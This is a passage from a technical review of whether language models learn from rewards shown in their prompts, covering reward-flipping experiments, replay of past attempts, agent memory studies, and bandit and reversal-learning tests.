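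Ties are likely on problems that a model has almost mastered. If its code is right 98% of the time, all 15 answers will be right in about 74% of cases. If the attempts in memory bring a model to this level under all three reward conditions, its scores will often be identical whether or not it uses the rewards. This may explain why the two GPT-5 models, which improved on more problems than any of the others, have the smallest proportion of reward-sensitive improvements, at about 5% each.

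The memories may also have contained little information. A model that solves a problem nine times out of ten will write five correct programs in a row 59% of the time. All five true rewards are then 1.0, so flipping them can't reverse any ranking. If the random rewards come from the same five attempts, they are identical to the true ones, and any difference between those two conditions is due to chance. Only memories containing attempts of clearly different quality can test whether a model prefers what scored higher, and Kwon and colleagues don't report how many there were.

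The smallest models, Qwen-3-4B and Llama, each improved on only 10 of their 60 problems, so there was hardly any gain to attribute to either repeated attempts or rewards.

It would help to know how often flipped or random rewards were strictly best, which the three categories don't show. If flipped rewards alone came first in about 14 pairs too, that would suggest the rewards made no difference. If they came first in only one or two, true rewards would have a clear advantage. Average scores would be more useful, for problems with some room to improve and memories that mix good and bad attempts.

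The results look rather different when Kwon and colleagues apply the same three categories to the growing-memory runs. On MBPP+, reward-sensitive problems made up half of all the improvements, more than the third that chance might produce without ties. If 20 of the 40 problems improved, for example, true rewards would have been strictly best in ten, compared with an expected six or seven. That excess is too small to establish an effect, though it would fit small advantages building up over many episodes. Kwon and colleagues describe the share as "only" half and stress that most improvement over the three benchmarks occurred regardless of reward.

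### Why the zero-reward experiment showed a drop

On ScienceWorld, these results seem to contradict the drop that Song and colleagues reported with zero rewards. The experiments differ in at least five ways:

| | Song and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen-3.5-9B, then Llama 3.1 8B |
| Rewards in the prompt | After each action, plus a total | A total for each episode |
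| Change to the rewards | All set to zero | Flipped, random or removed |
| Instructions | Try something different, or aim for higher rewards | Imitate high-return episodes and avoid repeating low-return behaviour |
| Main score | Best episode so far | Each episode |

Setting rewards to zero probably differs in an important way from removing them, because only zeros mark partly successful attempts as worthless. Kwon and colleagues set every reward to zero on programming problems, but only to test whether the model would repeat its old code less often, not to compare scores.

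The rewards for single actions may matter just as much. In a sample prompt from Song and colleagues, the model has to change the state of some water. It gets 3 points for going to the bathroom, 66 for focusing on the water, 2 for turning on the stove and none for its other actions. These rewards show which three steps were useful. With only a total of 71 at the end of the episode, the model would have to work that out by comparing whole episodes or using what it knows about science. Song and colleagues' model therefore had more useful information to lose when they changed the rewards.

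The models also started from very different levels. In the study by Song and colleagues, ReAct, an agent with no memory of earlier episodes, scored 69 out of 100. Qwen-3.5-9B averaged −42 when Kwon and colleagues gave it attempts from finished runs. If −100 is the lowest possible score, at least four in ten of those episodes must have ended with a penalty for a disastrous action. A model at this level can improve a lot just by avoiding such actions, and it may be able to recognize a mistake without any score when an episode breaks off right after the wrong action. Penalties this large also make the average very noisy. With 40 tasks and three seeds, one episode that ends at −100 instead of 50 lowers the mean by 1.25 points.

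A plot of the best score so far does not show such penalties once the model has had a good episode. It can also turn a slight advantage per attempt into a wide gap, as in the earlier example of 1% and 2% success rates.

Instructions are a less convincing explanation for the disagreement on ScienceWorld, because both prompts included explicit instructions to use the rewards. They could matter more for programming, where Kwon and colleagues only told the model that it would see earlier attempts with their test success rates and asked it to return code. They did not ask it to improve on the earlier scores.

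The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. The interval for true against removed rewards on ScienceWorld extends to 10.6 points in favour of true rewards. Song and colleagues found that the best-so-far score with true rewards was 13 points above that of repeated separate tries. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but a drop of 5 or even 10 points from removing rewards would be a large part of that advantage and still fit inside the interval. Both results could therefore be right even if the models used the rewards to the same extent.

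Rerunning Song and colleagues' prompt and model with the rewards removed or shuffled would settle much of this. Kwon and colleagues also left out the abstract-writing task, which provided the earlier study's strongest evidence.

Another result from Song and colleagues is compatible with the newer study. They examined the attention heads of Qwen3-32B, the components that control how much the model draws on each earlier part of its text. The prompts contained five creative-writing attempts, each with a reward of 1 or 10 assigned at random. In 597 of 2,048 heads, attention to an attempt was significantly correlated with its reward, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Since the rewards were random, the quality of the writing can't explain this. Of these heads, 249 attended more to attempts with high rewards and 348 to attempts with low ones. The reward therefore affects processing inside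 the model, but the analysis doesn't show that it improves the next attempt, which might be much the same without it.

### In-context learning instead of reinforcement learning?

Kwon and colleagues conclude that the process they studied is a special case of in-context learning, not reinforcement learning in the prompt. They compare rewards to the labels in Min and colleagues' experiments, where random labels barely reduced the models' performance. In their view, the benefit comes from seeing attempts at the task. They support this with two other kinds of experiment. One tests which past attempts the model repeats, and the other tests how damaging the attempts affects the results.

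The comparison with labels is reasonable, but it doesn't imply that rewards are unimportant. Later studies of labels showed that an effect is easy to miss, and the reward experiments have similar weaknesses. They use small and mid-range models, put five or ten programming attempts in the prompt, and include many problems on which the model's score didn't improve. If rewards behave like labels, a larger effect might appear under other conditions.

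A model can do both in-context learning and reinforcement learning to some degree. Kwon and colleagues found a small preference for high-reward attempts when they measured how likely the model was to repeat particular programs. Their performance results still support the claim that these models improve mostly for reasons other than the reward.

They limit their conclusions to direct in-context reinforcement learning and exclude methods such as Reflexion, which did about as well as true rewards when they tried it on ScienceWorld. They acknowledge that other prompts might make models more responsive, and that models trained specifically to learn from reward histories might behave differently. They also say they didn't fully explore tasks in which the rewards contradict what the model already prefers to do.

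The paper's summary of its evidence is broader than its experiments. It reports that models were insensitive to reward across six models and three benchmarks, but only the fixed-memory experiment on programming problems included all six. The ScienceWorld results cover two. The abstract adds that the finding holds when the prompt tells the model to explore or to reason about the rewards. But for the programming prompts that ask the model to try a different direction or to write down a short thought first, the paper reports how often the model repeated old attempts, not whether its scores changed. The study appeared only in October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

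Model size may be the most important limit. Kwon and colleagues note that they tested no models with more than 100 billion parameters. In their experiment, stronger models were no more likely to have reward-sensitive problems, but those models may also have had more ties at the maximum score. In the label-flipping experiments of Wei and colleagues, small models largely ignored flipped labels, while some of the largest followed them most of the time. A weak response to flipped rewards at 9 billion parameters is therefore a poor guide to how a much larger model would respond.

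## Which past attempts the model repeats

Kwon and colleagues also measured replay, the model's tendency to repeat past attempts. If the model learns from rewards, it should repeat the best attempts more than the worst. They found that seeing an attempt makes the model more likely to repeat it, and that the attempt's reward changes this likelihood only slightly. But the paper's headline figure understates the reward's share of this effect, and copying alone can't explain why scores improve.

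### Two measures of replay

For each programming problem, Kwon and colleagues collected ten attempts by Qwen-3.5-9B and put them in the prompt. They tracked the attempt with the lowest reward and the one with the highest.

One measure is how much likelier an attempt becomes because it is in the memory. The experimenters calculate the probability that the model would write exactly that program, then delete the program from the memory and calculate it again:

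$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\,\log\frac{p_{\text{with}}}{p_{\text{without}}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{with}}$ and $p_{\text{without}}$ are the two probabilities, and $n$ is the program's length in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. Kwon and colleagues call the result the leave-one-out difference.

With no rewards in the prompt, the difference for the worst attempt is 0.416. Each token of that program is therefore typically 52% more likely when the program is in the memory ($e^{0.416} \approx 1.52$). Over 50 tokens, this makes the whole program about a billion times more likely. It can still be a rare output, because any exact text of that length may have a tiny probability to begin with.

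The other measure is how often the model actually repeats a past attempt. Kwon and colleagues sampled 500 programs per condition and counted those that matched an attempt in the memory. They compared the programs' parsed structure, so differences in layout didn't affect the count.

| Prompt | Log-probability effect, worst / best attempt | Replay of worst / best attempt | Outputs matching any of the ten |
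|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | – | 0.7% / 1.1% | 16.3% |
| Attempts without rewards | 0.416 / 0.162 | 3.1% / 1.8% | 34.3% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 0.360 / 0.173 | 2.5% / 3.0% | 30.5% |
| Tracked attempt's reward flipped | 0.474 / 0.145 | 3.0% / 1.6% | 30.5–32.4% |

Short programming problems often have only a few natural solutions, so 16.3% of the outputs matched one of the ten attempts even when the model couldn't see them. Showing the attempts without rewards doubled that share.

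The log-probability effect is larger for the worst attempt than for the best, but this doesn't mean the model prefers bad programs. A program that is already likely can't become much likelier. If its tokens typically have a probability of 85%, the measure can't exceed about 0.16. Good programs for the same problem also tend to resemble one another, so deleting one may have little effect while similar ones remain.

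### How large is the reward's effect?

The log-probabilities all change in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts. A true low reward makes the worst attempt less likely, a true high reward makes the best one more likely, and flipping either reward has the opposite effect. But Kwon and colleagues estimate that the reward's effect is only about 14% of the effect of having the attempt in context.

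That figure comes from the worst attempt and compares a flipped reward with a missing one. The effect is 0.416 with no rewards in the prompt (the exposure effect) and 0.474 with the worst attempt's reward flipped, and the difference of 0.058 is 14% of 0.416. With the true reward, the effect is 0.360, so the difference between a true and a flipped reward is 0.114, or about 27% of the exposure effect. It rises to about 32% when the experimenters flip all ten rewards instead of one. For the best attempt, the difference between a true and a flipped reward is 17% of the exposure effect.

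The replay rates give more support to the idea that the model learns from reward. Showing the model the best attempt without a reward raised the rate at which it repeated that attempt by 0.7 percentage points, and adding the true reward raised it by another 1.2. Without rewards, the model repeated the worst attempt more often than the best (3.1% versus 1.8%). With true rewards, it repeated the best more often (3.0% versus 2.5%), and with random rewards it again repeated the worst more often (3.6% versus 1.0%).

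These differences are small, the events are rare, and the paper gives no standard errors. If each condition had only 500 outputs, a rate of 3.0% would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the 1.2-point increase could easily be chance. The total was probably larger, since 16.3% of 500 isn't a whole number. But the results also vary between the paper's tables. With its reward flipped, the best attempt has a replay rate of 1.6% in the main text and 2.4% in the appendix, and the worst has 3.0% and 3.6%. When true rewards were written as words, the model still replayed the worst attempt more often than the best, at 2.9% to 2.1%. The evidence that the model responds to the reward is reasonably consistent in direction, but the exact ratio between the effects of reward and exposure is uncertain.

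Kwon and colleagues conclude from the replay results that the model improves by imitating its past attempts. The numbers fit that claim poorly if imitation means copying whole programs. Without rewards, exposure raised replay of the worst attempt by 2.4 points and of the best by only 0.7, which would tend to lower the average score. Yet scores in the growing-memory experiment improved about as much without rewards as with them. The improvement must come from something other than exact copies of these two programs, such as reusing parts of several attempts or correcting their mistakes. The replay experiment can't show which, because its results include match counts but no scores.

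### Position, repetition and instructions

The order of the attempts had a much bigger effect than any change to the rewards. When Kwon and colleagues moved the best attempt to the end of the memory, its replay rate rose from 3.0% to 13.2%, or 14.9% according to the appendix. At the beginning, the rate was 5.5%. If the best attempt's position is otherwise random, these figures imply that the model repeats it only about 1.4% of the time when it is in the middle, barely more than when the model can't see it. Adding five extra copies of the best attempt raised the rate to 22.8%.

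The same changes barely affected how often the model repeated the worst attempt. It did so 3.2% of the time when that attempt came last and 3.5% with the five extra copies. (The appendix's discussion attributes the large increases to the worst attempt instead of the best, but its table agrees with the main text.) So the model copies a prominent program much more often if the program is good.

Kwon and colleagues conclude that position matters more than reward, but the experiment can't completely separate the two. The best attempt was shown with a high reward and the worst with a low one, so the difference between 13.2% and 3.2% could come from the model's own evaluation of the code, from the rewards or from both. Putting the best attempt last with a false low reward would help separate these explanations. The reward would be irrelevant even in the most influential position if the replay rate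 stayed near 13%, but a sharp fall would mean that reward matters a great deal for the attempts the model is most likely to copy.

Two changes meant to discourage copying had little effect. Setting all ten rewards to zero lowered the share of outputs that matched the memory from 30.5% to about 27%. Since 16.3% match without any memory, the zeros removed about a fifth of the matches above that baseline. Replay of the best attempt fell from 3.0% to 1.7%, but replay of the worst fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%, presumably because its reward was already low.

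An instruction to try "a meaningfully different direction from the shown history" left the overall share of replays at about 30%. The instruction is hard to follow when the memory already contains the natural solution, and the same prompt tells the model not to imitate "the repeated failures", which could leave it free to imitate successes. But replay of the worst attempt didn't fall either, staying at 2.4%.

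When the model wrote a short thought before its answer, it repeated the best attempt 5.7% of the time and the worst 1.3%, compared with 3.0% and 2.5% without the thought. The overall share of copies fell only slightly. This result is consistent with Monea and colleagues' suggestion that models may need to reason explicitly to learn from mistakes. However, Kwon and colleagues didn't combine the written thought with flipped rewards, so the model may have used the thought to check the code rather than to compare the scores.

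### Damaged attempts

To find out what the model takes from its past attempts, Kwon and colleagues damaged them. They started with ten attempts from the end of a growing-memory run and changed them in three ways. They shuffled the middle lines or actions, spliced two attempts together in blocks of one to three lines, or inserted a random token that made the program fail to compile. For comparison, they also tried fresh attempts made without memory, attempts at other tasks, and random code or actions. These are Qwen-3.5-9B's mean scores, with standard deviations over five samples:

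| Memory | MBPP+ | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts | 0.250 ± 0.021 | −32.5 ± 4.5 |
| Attempts from a finished run | 0.245 ± 0.032 | −42.2 ± 2.9 |
| The same, shuffled | 0.243 ± 0.023 | −38.6 ± 6.1 |
| The same, spliced | 0.251 ± 0.025 | −39.7 ± 5.9 |
| The same, with a stray token | 0.242 ± 0.021 | – |
| Attempts at another task | 0.122 ± 0.017 | −43.0 ± 4.1 |
| Random code or valid actions | 0.102 ± 0.012 | −68.2 ± 3.9 |

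None of the three kinds of damage lowered the score noticeably. In one shuffled ScienceWorld episode, the agent focuses on a potato twice in a row and later moves it without focusing on it again. Memories full of such episodes worked as well as intact ones. Kwon and colleagues infer that the model relies on the surface form of its attempts rather than on whether they make sense.

That inference goes too far, because the damage leaves most of the useful content in place. A shuffled episode still mentions the potato, the red box and the actions the task requires. A program with one stray token still contains its whole method, and any competent programmer could repair it. The splicing may also be milder than it sounds. The paper describes it as mixing segments from different tasks, but its printed example mixes two solutions to the same problem, calculating Bell numbers, so the result contains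 the right formula twice even though it doesn't run.

The stray-token result is also evidence against blind copying. An exact copy of a program with a stray token would fail every test. If the model had copied 30% of the time, as it did with intact programs and true rewards, and the copied programs were of average quality, its mean score should have fallen from 0.245 to about 0.17. The actual mean was 0.242, so the model must usually have repaired the programs or written its own.

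A more basic problem is that the experiment doesn't include a model without memory. In the fixed-memory experiment with five attempts, the same model did no better than its no-memory baseline on 22 of 30 MBPP+ problems. Ten intact attempts may not have helped much here either, in which case there was little benefit for the damage to remove. Without a no-memory comparison, it is also unclear whether attempts at other tasks are useless or harmful.

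Kwon and colleagues also conclude that the attempts have to be at the same task. The evidence is strong on MBPP+, where attempts at other problems halved the score. On ScienceWorld, attempts at another task (−43.0) did about as well as the model's own history on the right task (−42.2), and only the fresh attempts did clearly better than both. They point out that ScienceWorld tasks share many actions and states, which could explain why attempts at other tasks do little harm there. But then task relevance isn't essential on ScienceWorld, at least compared with the kind of memory that a growing-memory run produces.

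The fresh attempts beat the model's own history by about 10 points on ScienceWorld, even though the history comes from a run in which the model had rewards to learn from. This is possibly because the model copies its earlier episodes in later ones, so ten episodes from one run vary less than ten independent attempts.

### Copying in other agents

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) ran a similar test on failed tool calls (tool calls are requests an agent sends to an outside program). He measured how likely a model was to write a faulty call before and after the prompt recorded that the call had failed. In all six models, which had 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, recording the failure made the same call more likely. The increase averaged about 1.03 per token on the logarithmic scale, which multiplies the odds of each token by 2.8. Among four candidate calls, the probability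 of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a reply that acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked. With this reply, the increase was still 83% of the full effect, so most of the harm came from having the text of the call in the prompt. The error message had a small effect that varied with the task. In simulated tool use, it made the failed call slightly more likely, perhaps because the message repeats the names in the call. When models repaired Python programs, real error messages made the failed code slightly less likely, but copying had a larger effect.

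This closely resembles what Kwon and colleagues found, but with a different kind of feedback and a better control for exposure. The models are very small, though, and Gumaan reports that the copying effect weakens as models get larger, while the effect of the error message doesn't improve. Larger models may therefore repeat fewer failures because they copy less.

As in the study by Kwon and colleagues, telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failure made exact repetition 2.6 times as common as under the standard method, because a model that always picks its most likely output makes the same choice again when given the same prompt. A model that samples its answers at random, like the Qwen model here, would have this problem less often.

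Copying also affects agents that handle a stream of different tasks. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that look up the most similar past tasks and put them in the prompt. The more similar the retrieved task was to the current one, the more similar the agent's output was to the stored output, which they call experience-following. This correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

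Their test of error propagation is more convincing. For an agent that plans a car's path, they retrieved the same past cases but replaced the agent's stored plans with correct ones, and performance improved at once. When the agent stored all its own plans, or only those that another language model approved, it fell further behind the corrected version as the run went on. Mistakes in memory were evidently causing new mistakes, which were then stored too.

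Xiong and colleagues also compared rules for what to store. These are the percentages of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed correctly in three different agents:

| What enters memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new; a fixed set of examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
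| Attempts that match the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every new record was worse than storing none, clearly so for two of the agents. The best rule for choosing records requires the correct answer, so it shows what an ideal filter could achieve. A poor filter that also deletes old records can do harm. For the agent that detects network attacks, deleting records that the language model judged unhelpful lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. As in Monea and colleagues' classification tasks, the reward is most useful here when outside code uses it to keep bad attempts out of the prompt.

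### Whether written lessons avoid the problem

When the prompt contains only Reflexion's written summary, the model has no old attempts to copy word for word. In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, about 12% of the outputs in this condition matched one of the ten attempts, compared with 16.3% when the model had no memory at all. The summary seems to have steered the model away from programs it would otherwise have written, which zero rewards and a direct instruction had both failed to do.

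Kwon and colleagues emphasise that when the prompt contained both the summary and the attempts, the log-probability effects returned to their usual size, 0.44 for the worst attempt and 0.14 for the best. But only 18% of outputs matched the memory, compared with 30.5% for attempts and true rewards without a summary. So adding the summary reduced copying even though the old programs were still in the prompt. The model repeated the worst attempt 1.4% of the time and the best 3.0%.

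A different risk with written lessons is that they may be wrong. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Under a stored rule, a task counted as complete once an object was next to a lit lamp, although the episode the rule came from contradicted this. The agent followed the rule and failed a task it could do without memory. To address this, the paper links each lesson to its original episode so that the agent can check the lesson against it.

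*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent can relearn a wrong lesson after it has been deleted. The agent acts on the lesson, the program stores the resulting episode, and the agent later draws the same lesson from that episode. The paper reports associations between old and new lessons that fit this account, but it does not show that the old lessons caused the new ones.

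They also compared several kinds of memory over ten rounds of updates. These are success rates on ScienceWorld tasks that the agents hadn't practised on:

| Memory | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 27.2% | 44.2% |
| Reflexion | 22.8% | 33.9% | 44.5% |
| Attempts | 20.0% | 43.8% | 51.7% |
| Lessons | 18.9% | 34.0% | 46.7% |
| Attempts and lessons | 7.2% | 36.3% | 56.3% |
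| Attempts, with temporary lessons | 30.6% | 52.6% | 54.1% |

Stored attempts did at least as well as stored lessons with all three models, so avoiding literal copying doesn't by itself make a memory better. Wang and colleagues' own method, in the last row, keeps the attempts, writes new guidance for a task when that seems useful and discards the guidance afterwards. It was the best method for two of the three models. Storing both attempts and lessons did worse than no memory with Llama but produced the highest score in the table with Gemma.

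*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) extracts lessons from an agent's episodes and records where each one came from. The lessons raised one measure of success on new tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark for agents, by up to 14.3 points. Like Wang and colleagues, Fang and colleagues measured success on new tasks rather than replay, so the gains don't show whether their agents repeated fewer old mistakes.

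## Bandit and reversal tasks, where only the reward is informative

Rewards may have had little effect in the programming experiments because the model could evaluate the programs without them. In a multi-armed bandit task, the model repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown payoffs, and only the rewards indicate which arms are better.

Suppose the arms are ten coloured buttons. A model can't know from pretraining whether red gives a higher reward than green. A list of past presses doesn't help unless it includes the rewards, because a press, unlike a written answer, shows no sign of its quality. The model may still favour a colour or position, so the experimenter reassigns the rewards from game to game. If the model still finds the best button more often than chance, it must have used the rewards.

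Bandits are also difficult because a player learns nothing about arms it never tries. Researchers score players by regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best arm every time. They often compare players with UCB (upper confidence bound), an algorithm that gives each arm an optimistic estimate of its reward and picks the highest, so it keeps testing arms it knows little about.

### A flip that the learner should follow

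In reversal learning, the better option changes partway through without warning. This is like flipping the rewards, except that the new rewards are true, so a player that ignores them keeps choosing what is now the worse option. In contrast, when Kwon and colleagues gave a good program a false low score, a model could ignore the score and still do well.

Here is a ten-trial example with two buttons, X and Y, only one of which pays on each trial. X is the better button for the first five trials and Y for the last five, with one exception in each half. Three players all start with X:

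- The copier presses whichever button it has pressed most often.
- The win-stay/lose-shift player repeats a press that paid and changes buttons after one that didn't.
- The reward-tracker keeps an estimated value $V$ for each button, starting at 0.5, and presses the button with the higher value. After a reward $r$ of 0 or 1, it updates the button it pressed: $V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$.

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total reward |
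|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button that pays | X | X | Y | X | X | Y | Y | Y | X | Y | |
| Copier | X | X | X | X | X | X | X | X | X | X | 5 |
| Win-stay/lose-shift | X | X | X | Y | X | X | Y | Y | Y | X | 5 |
| Reward-tracker | X | X | X | X | X | X | X | Y | Y | Y | 6 |

The tracker's value for X falls from 0.76 to 0.53 after the unlucky third trial, which isn't enough to make it switch. After the losses on trials 6 and 7, the value is 0.38, and the tracker moves to Y. The win-stay/lose-shift player responds to the reversal one trial sooner, but it also responds to both exceptions. The total scores are almost the same, so the order of a player's choices is more informative than its score. Without the reversal, the copier's choices would look like those of an excellent learner.

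If the better button always gives a reward and the other never does, win-stay/lose-shift is the best strategy. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) reports that humans typically made one error after each reversal in such a task, while macaques needed several trials to adjust.

A player can also fail a reversal because it gives old rewards too much weight. Suppose pressing X is rewarded 80% of the time and pressing Y 20% of the time for 50 trials, and then the two rates swap. If the player averages all of X's rewards equally, that average will fall from 80% towards 20% without reaching it. If it always presses the button with the higher average, it will probably never switch. So failing to reverse doesn't prove that a model ignores rewards.

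### Poor exploration and unread rewards

Early results with off-the-shelf models were poor. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a choice of five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. GPT-4 played ten 100-round games with a basic prompt that listed every past press and reward. In five of them, it never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds.

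This failure doesn't necessarily mean that a model can't learn from reward. A "greedy" algorithm, which tries each button once and then always picks the one with the best average so far, failed in the same way in 48% of games. It relies entirely on the rewards but doesn't explore. UCB failed in only 2% of games.

A better measure of reward use is how often GPT-4 picked the button with the best average so far. It did so 52% of the time from the raw list and 99% of the time when code supplied the number of presses and average payoff for each button. Much of its difficulty was evidently in adding up the rewards. Only one of the designs that Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried worked well, and it combined these summaries with a hint to explore and step-by-step reasoning. These are 2023 models, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current ones, but it is still important to distinguish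 exploring from reading the rewards.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested directly for copying in Gemma 2, a family of open models from 2024, using a bandit with ten buttons. They filled the prompt with random presses and their payoffs, repeated the last press up to 100 times, and recorded what the model pressed next. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its payoff was low. Schmied and colleagues call this frequency bias. The 27-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button only 14% of the time, close to the 10% chance that it was the best one.

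So the copier in the example describes the smallest model fairly well, but not the largest. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, was greedy, mostly staying with the best button it had found. In ordinary 50-step games it tried about 65% of the buttons when it could reason first, and only about 25% when it couldn't. When the experimenters made it try every button at the start, it came close to UCB, which suggests that it could use the rewards well once it had them.

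A model's choice can also contradict its own reasoning. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter model to calculate UCB's estimates and then act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations, but in those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time. It more often pressed the best button it had already tried.

More recent models can explore just as little. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 chose between two planets, X and Y, that might contain gold. Each model played 200 games of 100 trials per condition and answered with a single letter, so it had no chance to reason. In one condition, X had gold 75% of the time and Y 25%. With the least random sampling, the models chose X on 95% to 98% of trials and switched planets after only 1% to 10% of failures.

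Gemini's choosing the better planet 98% of the time could reflect learning or just a preference for X, because the models almost always chose X first and always choosing X would have scored 100%. The condition with equal rewards helps to separate the two explanations. When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, Gemini chose X on only 61% of trials. Its preference for X should be the same in both conditions, so the rise to 98% must come from the rewards.

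Wang and colleagues also fitted the reward-tracker's formula to the choices. The fitted learning rate was between 0.09 and 0.22 with equal payoffs and between 0.17 and 0.33 with unequal ones, compared with 0.3 in the example. The models picked the option with the higher estimated value almost every time. A player like this responds to reward but can get stuck on one option after a few lucky or unlucky trials.

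### When the better option changes

*Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 models, including o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o (all now old), a reversal task as part of a larger set of psychological tests. One option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two rates swapped after trial 20. Most models followed something like win-stay/lose-shift, but the five lowest-scoring ones stuck with their first choice after the swap.

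A model that follows win-stay/lose-shift does use the reward, but it needs only the latest one. To test whether models could do more, Li and colleagues gave them one option that always won and one that always lost, and swapped the two every two trials, 20 times in a row. No model discovered the pattern. After the first two trials, win-stay/lose-shift always loses the first trial of each pair and wins the second, so it wins about 50% of the time, the same as guessing, while a player that understood the pattern would never lose.

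The models also played a card-sorting game where they had to work out from feedback whether to match cards by shape, colour or number. The rule changed every 12 trials. Average accuracy was 80% for shape, 44% when the rule changed to colour and 26% when it changed to number, about what guessing among four cards would give. When the rule returned to shape, accuracy rose to 76%. Li and colleagues describe the models as defaulting to shape. Since shape was also the first rule, the models may have preferred it from the start or failed to abandon it after it had worked. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) similarly reports that GPT-4o's card-sorting mistakes usually came from continuing to follow the old rule.

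One way to reduce such preferences is to use meaningless options. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), a model answers "left" or "right" to each of four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "zir", which change from session to session. At unannounced points, the correct answers to all four words swap at once. A player that understands this structure can infer from one failed answer that the other three have changed too, but win-stay/lose-shift applied to each word separately can't make that inference.

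Training on human choices doesn't necessarily make a model better at reversals. Binz and colleagues built Centaur by training a Llama model on human choices in 160 psychology experiments, and they proposed using it to simulate human participants. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had it play a 100-trial bandit 32 times. One option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped after trial 50. On average, Centaur shifted only weakly towards the newly better option, and the original Llama model adapted better. In some runs Centaur chose the same option every time, even after the swap, and in others it seemed to choose at random.

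Yet Centaur was better than Llama at predicting another player's next choice in this task. Namazova and colleagues explain how both results can be true. If a player chooses X 55 times and then Y 45 times, a model that always predicts the previous choice will be right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first, but it will never reverse when it plays by itself. Training on human choices may have taught Centaur to repeat the last choice more than to follow the payoffs. The evidence for this is indirect because Centaur was predicting a simulated player that tracked rewards, not a person. Li and colleagues found that Centaur did no better than its base model on their tests.

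The most recent reversal evidence comes from agents that use tools. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave models three groups of scheduling tools with neutral names. All three groups did the same job, but only one worked at a time, and a tool from the wrong group returned a bare failure message. Group A worked first, and after turn 15 only group B did. After turn 40, the test continued in three versions, in which B kept working, A worked again, or a third group, C, worked for the first time. These are the percentages of turns on which the agents then completed the task, from 16 runs each:

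| Model | B keeps working | Return to A | Change to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

All four models had the most difficulty with a group that had never worked before. GPT-5.5 did best by calling several groups each turn. This was safe but wasteful, since only a quarter of its calls after the change to C went to tools that worked. DeepSeek's averages combine runs in which it found the working group early with runs in which it committed to a group and kept using it after that group stopped working.

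Ye then told the agents to follow a win-stay/lose-shift strategy, reusing the tool that had worked most recently and switching groups after a failure. He measured accuracy as the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. These two stronger models could evidently already read the success and failure messages but didn't use them to narrow their choices unless told to. The other two models barely improved, and the test can't show whether they misread the feedback or failed to follow the instruction.

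### Networks trained to learn from reward

Some transformers, the type of network that most language models use, learn from rewards in context because researchers trained them to. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and saved its whole history on each, from the first mistakes to competent play. They then trained a transformer to predict every action from the history before it, by minimising

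$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\!\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\right).$$

Here $a_t^{(n)}$ is the action at step $t$ of task $n$, $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is the history of observations, actions and rewards up to that point, and $o_t^{(n)}$ is the current observation.

The network learns to use reward because the actions it has to predict depend on it, even though the formula has no term for maximising it. If the algorithm presses a button, earns nothing and then tries another, a network that ignored the reward would predict the next press badly.

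One bandit task had ten arms and 100 trials. During training, the reward was more likely to be under an odd-numbered arm in 95% of cases. In the test, the same was true of even-numbered arms. The trained network still learned during the test and did better than RL², an earlier method that trains a network by reinforcement learning to adapt to new tasks. The reversal was nearly complete, though rewards had sometimes been under even-numbered arms in training.

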